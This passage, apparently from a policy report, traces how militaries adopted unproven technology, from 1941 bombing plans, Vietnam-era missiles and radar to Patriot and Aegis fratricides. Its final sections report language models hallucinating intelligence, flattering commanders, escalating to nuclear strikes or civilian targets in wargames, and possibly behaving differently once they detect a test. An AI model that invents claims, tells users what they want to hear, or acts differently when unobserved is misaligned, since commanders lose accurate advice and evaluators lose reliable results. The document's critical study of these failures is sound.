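- Each group could fly 8 missions a month for the six months of good weather, or 48 in all.
- After rounding up for each type of target, the plan needed 98 groups, or 6,860 bombers.

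The figure of 2.25 was the most important number in the plan and one of the least certain. If the planners had chosen 3 instead, they would have calculated a need for more than 12,000 bombers by the same method.

The planners were more openly doubtful about whether the bombers could survive. In their section on escort fighters, they admitted that nobody had yet shown that a bomber could fight off modern interceptors in daylight, and they recommended building 13 escort fighters for a trial. They still judged deep daylight raids feasible if the bombers flew fast and high, in large numbers and with enough guns.

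The plan shaped the whole air force. *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that the plan called for more than 63,000 aircraft and 2.1 million people when the army had ordered only about 300 heavy bombers for the year. Early combat seemed to confirm the doctrine. The follow-on plan of 1942, in *A.W.P.D.-42 Requirements for Air Ascendancy, Tab C, Bombing Accuracy*, declares precise daylight bombing "perfectly feasible". Its evidence came from a few raids on occupied Europe by one poorly trained group, and the planners conceded that this was too little to measure accuracy precisely.

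Deep raids into Germany tested both assumptions. On 14 October 1943 the Eighth Air Force, which flew the American raids from Britain, sent about 290 bombers to the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60 of them. It then suspended raids that deep until early 1944, when long-range escort fighters arrived in large numbers.

The government appointed a team of civilian and military investigators, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, to study the results of the bombing. Its *Summary Report* found that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Many of the others fell on nearby buildings or in open fields. Accuracy improved during the war, peaking at 70% in February 1945.

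The 1941 plan did not say what share of bombs would fall inside that circle, but its figures for wartime error imply a circular error probable of about 970 feet, which would put about half the bombs inside it. The 20% that the Survey measured corresponds to about 1,760 feet. By the planners' own arithmetic, each target would have needed more than three times the force they had allowed. The comparison is rough, because bombers in formation released their loads together and often aimed by radar through cloud, so their bombs did not scatter independently as the formula requires. But it agrees with Air & Space Forces Magazine's judgement that the planners' allowances for accuracy and losses, though large, were too small.

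American commanders defended the doctrine for longer than the evidence justified. The British had already given up most daylight bombing because of their losses and wanted the Americans to join them at night. In January 1943, Major General Ira Eaker, who commanded the Eighth Air Force, persuaded Winston Churchill to accept American bombing by day. Escort fighters took another year to arrive in numbers, and bombing accuracy took two years to peak.

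Still, the bombing doctrine turned out much better than the torpedo programme. The Survey judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe. The 1941 planners had listed 27 synthetic oil plants as targets, and attacks on such plants in 1944 left the German air force desperately short of fuel. The planners had chosen some of the right targets but badly underestimated the losses involved in hitting them. The United States could replace those losses because it went on to buy nearly 35,000 strategic bombers. A country with a smaller economy would have run out of aircraft and crews before learning which parts of the doctrine were sound.

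### Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam

After the Korean War, American planners expected fighters to destroy bombers with guided missiles, often from beyond visual range. The F-4 Phantom, which became the main fighter of both the Navy and the Air Force, entered service without a built-in gun. It carried the Sparrow, which followed radar reflections from the target, and the Sidewinder, which homed in on heat. The Navy closed its Fleet Air Gunnery Unit in 1960, and both services increasingly used their fighter squadrons to bomb ground targets as well.

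The targets over North Vietnam were small fighters turning hard at low altitude. Between June 1965 and September 1968, American pilots fired almost 600 missiles and scored about one kill for every ten attempts. *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, reports 29 hits from 187 Sidewinders (16%) and 27 from 340 Sparrows (8%) in the early part of the war. According to War on the Rocks, the Americans shot down about two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, compared with ten in Korea. Historians have since lowered the Korean figure, so the decline was probably smaller than it seemed at the time.

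In July 1968 the Navy told Captain Frank Ault to examine the whole process of buying, maintaining and firing these missiles. Naval Air Systems Command published his findings in 1969 as the *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review*, usually called the Ault Report. Its most revealing figures cover the Sparrow from the factory to combat.

| What has to work | New from the factory | Fleet firings at home | Combat |
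|---|---|---|---|
| Radar control and missile guidance | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Motor ignites | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze sets off the warhead | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| All of these together | 57% | 23% | 13% |

Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In combat, 0.34 × 0.75 × 0.68 × 0.74 is about 0.13, or 13%. The CSBA figure of 8% is lower, probably because it covers a different set of firings. No step looks hopeless on its own, and an official who saw only the fuze results might have thought the missile fairly good.

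The missiles' original success rate fell by more than half without any enemy involvement. The factory figures came from new missiles, while pilots fired missiles that crews had repeatedly loaded, flown and unloaded. The radar control system in older Phantoms was also hard to keep working, and its more advanced successor typically failed after five to ten hours. Test-firing worn equipment under realistic conditions at home would have revealed most of the problem before the war.

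Crews also had difficulty using the missiles in combat. The Sparrow's designers had planned for a large bomber flying straight at high altitude. Against a turning fighter near the ground, the aircraft's computer could not show the correct firing zone, so pilots had to judge it by eye. Experienced fighter pilots practising on an instrumented range took about half their simulated shots from outside the zone. The Sparrow also needed about five seconds between the decision to fire and the launch, a long time in a turning fight.

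The obstacles Ault found were mostly routine, and he does not describe anyone who defended the missiles as stubbornly as Christie had defended his exploder. Earlier reviews had repeatedly made the same recommendations, but the kill rate stayed below what the Navy wanted. Fixed-price contracts encouraged manufacturers to spend little on quality control, and the Navy had paid for better performance while reliability stayed poor. Some squadrons had gone to sea with aircraft that had never fired a missile. Between his team's first and last meetings, the Navy fired another 12 Sparrows in combat without shooting anything down.

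The Navy put much of its effort into training. On Ault's recommendation, it opened a fighter weapons school, now known as TOPGUN, at Miramar, California, in 1969. He also asked for instrumented ranges, more practice missiles and at least one test firing a year from every fighter. He wanted the Navy to freeze the missile designs and spend the money on reliability, but warned that a true dogfight missile would need a new design.

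*A Review of the Management of Air Force Air-to-Air Missiles* notes that the Air Force had joined the Navy's Sparrow and Sidewinder programmes. But the Air Force relied more on changes to equipment. It hung gun pods under its Phantoms in 1967 and then introduced the F-4E, which had a built-in cannon. It did not begin Red Flag, its large, realistic exercises, until 1975.

When heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy shot down about twelve aircraft for each one it lost, by the usual count, while the Air Force's ratio stayed near two to one. The missiles had hardly improved. CSBA puts the Sparrow's success rate in 1972 and 1973 at 11% and the Sidewinder's at 19%. Training is therefore the most likely reason for the Navy's success, but the comparison overstates the training's effect because the Navy fought fewer air battles than the Air Force, and mostly closer to the coast, where its radar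 ships could warn its pilots.

By the 1991 Gulf War, 51% of Sparrow shots and 67% of Sidewinder shots hit their targets. The planners of the 1950s had been right that missiles would take over air combat, but the Sparrow did not hit more often than it missed until a quarter of a century after its first heavy use in Vietnam. Keeping a gun in the aircraft and a gunnery school open during those years would have cost very little compared with the fighters and crews that the services lost.

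## What happened when warning and engagement decisions were first automated?

Unlike the torpedo and the bomber, radar supplied information and left people to decide whether to attack. Britain reorganised its air defences around radar in the late 1930s, when the sets were still crude, and used these defences to win the Battle of Britain. American crews with far better equipment shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly aircraft in 2003. The British had practised handling doubtful reports, and they usually had more time to question them.

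### British radar and the filter room

In February 1935 Robert Watson-Watt, head of the National Physical Laboratory's radio department, proposed finding aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. The government authorised five stations, and the one at Bawdsey in Suffolk was working by August 1936, according to Purbeck Radar. Watson-Watt's team used long radio waves and tall fixed masts because engineers already knew how to build such equipment, although shorter waves promised better accuracy.

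Watson-Watt later defended this approach with the slogan "Give them the third best to go on with", arguing that the second best comes too late and the best never comes (International Churchill Society, 2022). He admitted that he had followed this "Cult of the Imperfect" unconsciously at the time, so the slogan is partly hindsight after a success. But the reasoning suited Britain, because war might come within a few years and engineers could keep improving the stations. The older warning devices, such as concrete mirrors that collected engine noise, gave only a few minutes' notice. The Royal Air Force (RAF) also kept the Observer Corps, whose volunteers tracked aircraft by eye and ear. In Kuo's terms, Britain gambled on a new capability without cutting an old one that it would need.

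Detecting bombers would achieve little if fighters could not find them. Henry Tizard, a chemist who chaired the government's committee of scientists on air defence, pressed the RAF to study the problem at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. The RAF's journal, *Air and Space Power Review*, also credits Sholto Douglas, a senior officer at the Air Ministry, with starting the experiments and approving their funding. From the summer of 1936, fighters at Biggin Hill practised intercepting mock raiders. Radar was not ready to guide them, so the organisers gave the ground controllers the kind of position reports they expected radar to supply.

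A controller had to steer a fighter towards a moving target using a plot that was already out of date. Exact calculation took too long, so Tizard suggested a short cut. The controller imagined a straight line between the fighter and the bomber, and estimated the angle A between that line and the bomber's course. He then sent the fighter off at the same angle to the line, on the same side. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed would meet at its tip. If they start a distance d apart, each has to fly

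distance to the meeting point = d / (2 cos A)

With d at 30 miles and A at 60 degrees, the fighter and the bomber each fly 30 miles. A faster fighter arrives first, and if the bomber turns, the controller imagines a new triangle. The trials convinced Tizard that fighters could intercept mass raids by day. He was much less hopeful about intercepting them at night, and the German night raids of late 1940 proved him right.

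The controllers also needed a single account of where the enemy was. The coastal stations measured distance well but were poor at measuring direction. At 80 miles, a 5-degree error in direction puts the reported position of an aircraft about 7 miles off, so two stations' reports of one raid could look like two raids. In 1937 Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey to work on this problem with the RAF. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* recounts that one reporting device was so unreliable that the staff soon abandoned it for the telephone.

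The group's solution was the filter room, where people compared the stations' reports before sending them to the fighter controllers. The staff could estimate a raid's position by drawing an arc around each station at the distance it had reported and finding where the arcs crossed. They also had to judge which reports to doubt. On 15 August 1940, according to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*, radar operators could not tell whether the blur on their screens was a fault or an enormous raid. They reported the blur, which did turn out to be a raid of that size, and the filter room checked the reports against one another.

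The system had failed badly a year earlier. On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, a radar fault produced a false report of aircraft approaching the Essex coast. British fighters took off to investigate, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing Pilot Officer Montague Hulton-Harrop. The incident became known as the Battle of Barking Creek.

In the usual account, a commander launched a whole squadron instead of six aircraft, and radar operators mistook the extra fighters for more raiders. Epoch Magazine gives a very different account, based on the squadrons' own records. The order to attack is also in dispute. According to *Prof Ged Martin recalls a tragic clash between RAF pilots*, the Spitfires' leader claimed that he had called off the attack, but the two pilots who fired insisted that they never heard him.

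According to *Barking Creek 1939*, an article on the commercial aviation blog MiGFlug, the RAF largely corrected its radar, identification and reporting procedures before the summer of 1940. Other faults may have lasted longer. MiGFlug's *The Radar Net That Won the Battle of Britain* describes a January 1940 research report that condemned the filter room as overloaded and too centralised. It is unclear whether the report was wrong or the RAF fixed the problems in time. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, refused to move filtering down to regional headquarters until the Air Staff compelled him to in October 1940. Britain therefore won the battle while its analysts and senior officers were still criticising and reorganising the command system.

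### USS Vincennes

By the 1980s a single warship could do much of this work. The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

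The ship's computer tapes survived, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew said. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found large differences.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A code of a type that airliners use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
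| Height near the time of firing | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | About 6,000 to 8,000 feet, in several accounts descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it left. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have let him pick up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the label stayed although the code never appeared again. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this but continued to treat the aircraft as a threat.

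The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The captain's four large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so somebody had to read it from a small panel of figures on a console. One petty officer kept announcing, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his own panel would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously reject information that contradicts that expectation.

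Another possible explanation is that the crew confused two aircraft because a track number was reused. Aegis first labelled the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another American ship, USS *Sides*. The number 4474 soon reappeared on the shared data link, attached to a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. The investigation's timeline gives this some support, because it records one operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and seeing a speed of 448 knots. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study, also examines the swapped numbers. If they caused the mistake, the crew's confusion was partly due to how the system reused track numbers.

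Rogers had also rearranged his command team for the Gulf, moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and giving that officer's usual post to someone with little experience. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the change reasonable but concluded that it removed a check on reports of air threats. The officer beside Rogers relayed a report that the aircraft was descending but did not look at the panel in front of him. His replacement repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorise the missiles.

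A machine's reputation can keep even people who aren't using it from speaking up. The captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless, and the Navy's historians say he recognised it as an airliner. But he kept quiet because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

The official conclusion was lenient. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found no culpable conduct aboard the ship and placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. That is a fair defence of the radar but a weak one of the whole system, because a vital fact was hard to see for the person who had to decide. Crowe himself asked for better displays, including an indication on the large screens of whether an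 aircraft was climbing or descending. He doubted that the false report of a descent had been decisive, but Crist thought it might have been.

Crist ordered a correction to local instructions that labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe backed recommendations to strengthen the air-defence coordinator's position, relieve the captain's air adviser of radio duties and require someone to confirm important reports. The Navy later funded a long research programme on how such teams work and make decisions under stress, and how to train them.

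### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, but Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

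Crews began using the automated Patriot system in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. Analysts later disputed how many Scuds they hit, but the Army left the war confident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had shown the software confusing types of target. Engineers never fully fixed the fault, and the crews' training and procedures did not address it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

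On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

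- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and not only those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification transponder had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could see little of the wider air picture.

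The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The ministry also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile was fired, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and a battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but with the computers in automatic mode, taking the launchers off standby let the first available one fire as soon as it became ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

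The official investigation found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated launch procedures (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). Hawley thought the crews in both incidents had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If, for illustration, the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The same error rate can be tolerable during a heavy missile attack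 but dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

The Board found that the operating procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting. It criticised the weak links between air-defence units and the poor performance of the encrypted identification system. Training exercises had already exposed the identification problem, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. It called for operators to have more control and, in passages that Hawley quotes, for training with "unbriefed surprises".

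The most immediate change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot batteries' authority to fire on their own decision, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because missiles often arrive too quickly for a distant headquarters to approve a shot. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested, and similar limits were still in force in 2017. The Army later added a fire coordination centre at battalion level, similar in concept to the command room of an Aegis cruiser, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. British commanders ordered identification checks after take-off and better cockpit warnings.

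### Practice, second opinions, time and feedback

All three forces trained before they fought, but they practised different things. The British rehearsed the whole process, from assessing a doubtful report to getting a fighter to the right place, and changed the method as they went. The *Vincennes* crew had trained on Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, and had practised their new seating arrangement, but they had never been in a real battle. Patriot crews mostly drilled fixed procedures, which Army investigators criticised for leaving too little room for judgement.

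A second source of information helps only if someone can use it. The filter room received reports from overlapping stations, and RAF pilots normally saw their targets before firing, though this did not save Hulton-Harrop at Barking Creek. Another ship was near the *Vincennes*, but its captain said nothing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

How long people had to decide depended partly on the speed and distance of the approaching aircraft or missile. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour takes 24 minutes to cover 80 miles, whereas Rogers learned of the threat about four minutes before he fired. Even perfect training would not have given a Patriot crew time for the kind of discussion held in the filter room. With such weapons, people have to do much of the questioning in advance, when they choose what the computer will treat as hostile and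 when it may fire.

British scientists and officers worked side by side, so complaints quickly reached people who could change the equipment. In *Strategy of the Boffins*, Cortes considers the civilian scientists' direct involvement essential to radar's success. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that military software causes more accidents when operators can comment only during final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Patriot fits this argument well. In a 2006 test of its revised software, Hawley's team again saw simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them. The test crews were also poorly trained, so the software was probably not the only cause.

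How an automated weapon system is used depends on the organisation as well as the technology. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with Aegis and concludes that armed forces can use similar technology in very different ways. Even the Navy's practices need constant upkeep. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and Task & Purpose reports that investigators found its watch team inadequately trained.

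The RAF was also lucky to have ten months after Barking Creek to correct its mistakes before the Battle of Britain began. The Patriot batteries had less than two weeks between shooting down the Tornado and the F/A-18, and the hurried correction they made in that time contributed to the second fatal shootdown.

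## How do learned systems differ from earlier unproven technology?

The Mark 14 torpedo's faults were in its design, controlled firings exposed them, and the repairs lasted. Faults in learned systems are harder to locate, harder to expose through testing, and harder to fix permanently. Such a system may still do a job better than the staff procedure it replaces, but its users can infer less from a good test result, and that result goes out of date sooner.

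### Why test results go out of date

The torpedo's engineers could write down what it had to do, which was to run at the depth its crew had set and explode under or against a ship. Nobody can describe as completely what a tank looks like in every possible picture, so developers collect images that people have labelled and adjust the software until its answers match the labels. The labels don't settle how the software should classify a burnt-out tank, an inflatable decoy or a tractor under a tarpaulin unless somebody thought to include such cases. For planning advice, there may be no agreed answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on nuclear crises but marks no answer right or wrong, partly because experts disagree so sharply.

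A learned system's performance also depends on how closely the conditions of use match its training and test data. Engineers call a difference between them distribution shift. Snow, dust, a new camera or a different flying height can all cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector finds 90% of tanks in the open but only 40% of those under camouflage nets. If one tank in ten in the test images is under a net, the detector finds

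0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

If the enemy then puts eight tanks in ten under nets, the same detector finds

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

A learned target detector can start missing half the tanks when conditions change, even though its software is the same, and its users may have no sign of the failure. The magnetic exploder on the Mark 14 torpedo had a similar weakness, because the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place. With a learned detector, an enemy who finds out what it misses will also create those conditions deliberately.

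Updates cause a different problem because they replace the version that was tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* describes a general-purpose model from July 2026 that scored higher overall than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose 14 percentage points to 50%. The rate, measured by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model with a high rate tends to guess when it could admit ignorance. Earlier that year, a Google update had cut the rate by 38 points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In both cases, a headquarters that had tested the old version would have known little about how far to trust the new one. It could refuse updates, but it would then miss the improvements too.

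Older weapons could also have faults that affected a whole force at once, as when every Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep. But a single model can take over work from many analysts who would have made different mistakes. If two analysts each wrongly accept 10% of false targets, and their errors are independent, both will accept only 1%. If both rely on the same model, the figure may be close to 10%. A second supplier helps only if its model makes different errors, and companies train their language models on much of the same text. The eight American and Chinese models that Jensen and colleagues tested advised against a country seeking nuclear weapons in nearly every response, which may be sound advice but does not amount to eight independent opinions.

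It is also hard to find out why a learned system gave a particular answer. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and an engineer cannot trace a fault to one of them the way Lockwood's staff traced one to the firing pin. Palantir advertises a platform, described by Wood and colleagues, whose users can ask in plain English for clarification of its outputs. But the explanation is another output, and may not describe what produced the first. In a simulated nuclear crisis reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a language model wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

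### Language models

Language models add the risk of invented claims that read well. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because they believed it carried materials for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the report behind the operation was false, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, citing a CNN investigation. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* adds that a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion.

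The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, according to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*. That probably made the error harder to notice, because a chatbot's guess in the standard format looks like any other report. CNN relied on anonymous sources and could not establish which chatbot the analyst used or what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear how much of the mistake was the analyst's. Officials caught the error by examining the underlying information, but only shortly before the planned boarding.

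Researchers call such inventions hallucinations, and tests from 2026 show that they remain common. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with 60% without search. On the research questions, search cut its rate of citing nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the cited source still did not support what the model had written. A staff officer who checked only that each cited report existed would miss most of these errors.

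Newer models do better. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that adds points for right answers, subtracts as many for wrong ones and ignores refusals to answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. The leading model scored 13 in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By November 2026, the leader on a revised version of the test was Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model could score 54 by answering 77% of the questions correctly and 23% wrongly, or by answering 54% correctly and declining the rest. The index contains no military questions, and it gives both models the same score even though the second would be much safer in an intelligence cell.

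AI models perform unevenly across tasks, so success at one staff job is weak evidence of success at another. Claude Fable 5 ranked first overall in June 2026, but its hallucination rate was 55%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* calls middling. Jensen and colleagues found the same unevenness in policy advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful of their eight models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the others.

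Answers also vary with the wording of a question, and sometimes when the wording stays the same. Jensen and colleagues, at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, put every question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 responses. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation. Reducing that variation would make the answers more repeatable, though not necessarily better.

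One model's rate of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points when the prompt included sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences had a significant effect on only three of the eight models. Changing the country that the model advised made a bigger difference. The average rate was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

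Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is the least studied of these weaknesses in military use. Srivatsan, a retired Indian naval officer, argues in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026) that a commander who already favours air strikes will receive target lists and few alternatives. This is plausible because the tendency is well documented in civilian use, but Srivatsan offers no measurements. A staff could measure sycophancy by asking a system the same question twice, hinting once that the commander prefers one answer and once that the commander prefers the opposite.

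### Tests of legal risk and escalation

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether language models would choose unlawful targets. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, including diplomacy and strikes on military, dual-use and civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each of three models, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

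| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The choice of model affected civilian strikes more than the region did, although only Llama and Gemini differed clearly, in statistical terms, in the number of strikes. Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate a death toll for each type of civilian or dual-use target. The average estimated toll of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them.

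A simulation allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so even Llama's civilian strikes were little more than 1% of the possible total. But the menu explicitly listed a hospital and a refugee camp as targets, so a model only had to avoid choosing them. Drinkall's test does not cover the harder task in a real headquarters of noticing that a building in a target folder has become a hospital. The three models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones.

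More researchers have studied escalation. Drinkall borrowed much of the set-up from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five models in that study escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with twelve later models, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

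In Payne's 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each model led a nuclear power and chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the games, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a rule that simulates accidents escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

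League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the game matters more than the model. Their AI players found ways out of a border crisis between two nuclear powers, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players began using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the researchers could not tell which difference from Payne's games was responsible.

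*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the rules affect the outcome. Across 320 games with four models, 65% of the basic games ended in war. The figure fell to 42.5% when the players could communicate, and rose to 100% when they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. Game theory predicts a similar effect, because players who know when a game will end have less reason to protect their future relationship. This is a concern for military planners, because their orders nearly always contain an objective and often a deadline.

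The models that Jensen and colleagues tested recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both their study and Payne's. One reason for the contrast is that a long game offers more chances to use a weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and if a model had a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn, its chance of using one at least once would be

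1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

In Payne's games, the three models did so in 64% to 86% of cases. The extra turns therefore explain only part of the difference, and the rest probably comes from hostile opponents, deadlines and the aim of winning. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models chose much as people did in the opening rounds of four simulated crises but diverged from them as the crises went on, a change that a test made up of single questions would not detect.

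These studies do not establish whether later models are safer, because each used different rules and none tested GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable. The models usually played national leaders, while a staff would use them as advisers and give them its own instructions and documents. Some recent models detect when they are being tested, so they may not behave the same way in a headquarters as in a simulation. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) recommends repeating each question, varying its wording and reporting each policy area separately, but warns that even a model tested this way may not be fit to inform national-security decisions.

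### Doctrine that comes back as advice

Srivatsan mainly argues that AI trained on a force's doctrine and history will recommend what that doctrine already prescribes. Planners build their assumptions about the enemy into the system, and the historical data reflect those assumptions too. The software can still generate unusual scenarios, but it gives them low confidence scores and they end up in an annex. Busy commanders accept whatever fits doctrine because only departures from it need justifying, and their acceptance strengthens the original assumptions.

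Srivatsan cites the 2026 war with Iran as evidence and writes that planning software rated Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz as unlikely. But he shows no output from any such software, and human planners have often trusted their own doctrine too much without software, as the drafters of the 1941 air plan did.

The narrower claim that models repeat doctrine has better evidence. In a small sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom League and Dawson quote, argue that models escalate because their training text contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson's own games suggest that the objective may matter more. Training text therefore probably affects which policies a model mentions, but nobody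 has shown how far it determines the advice.

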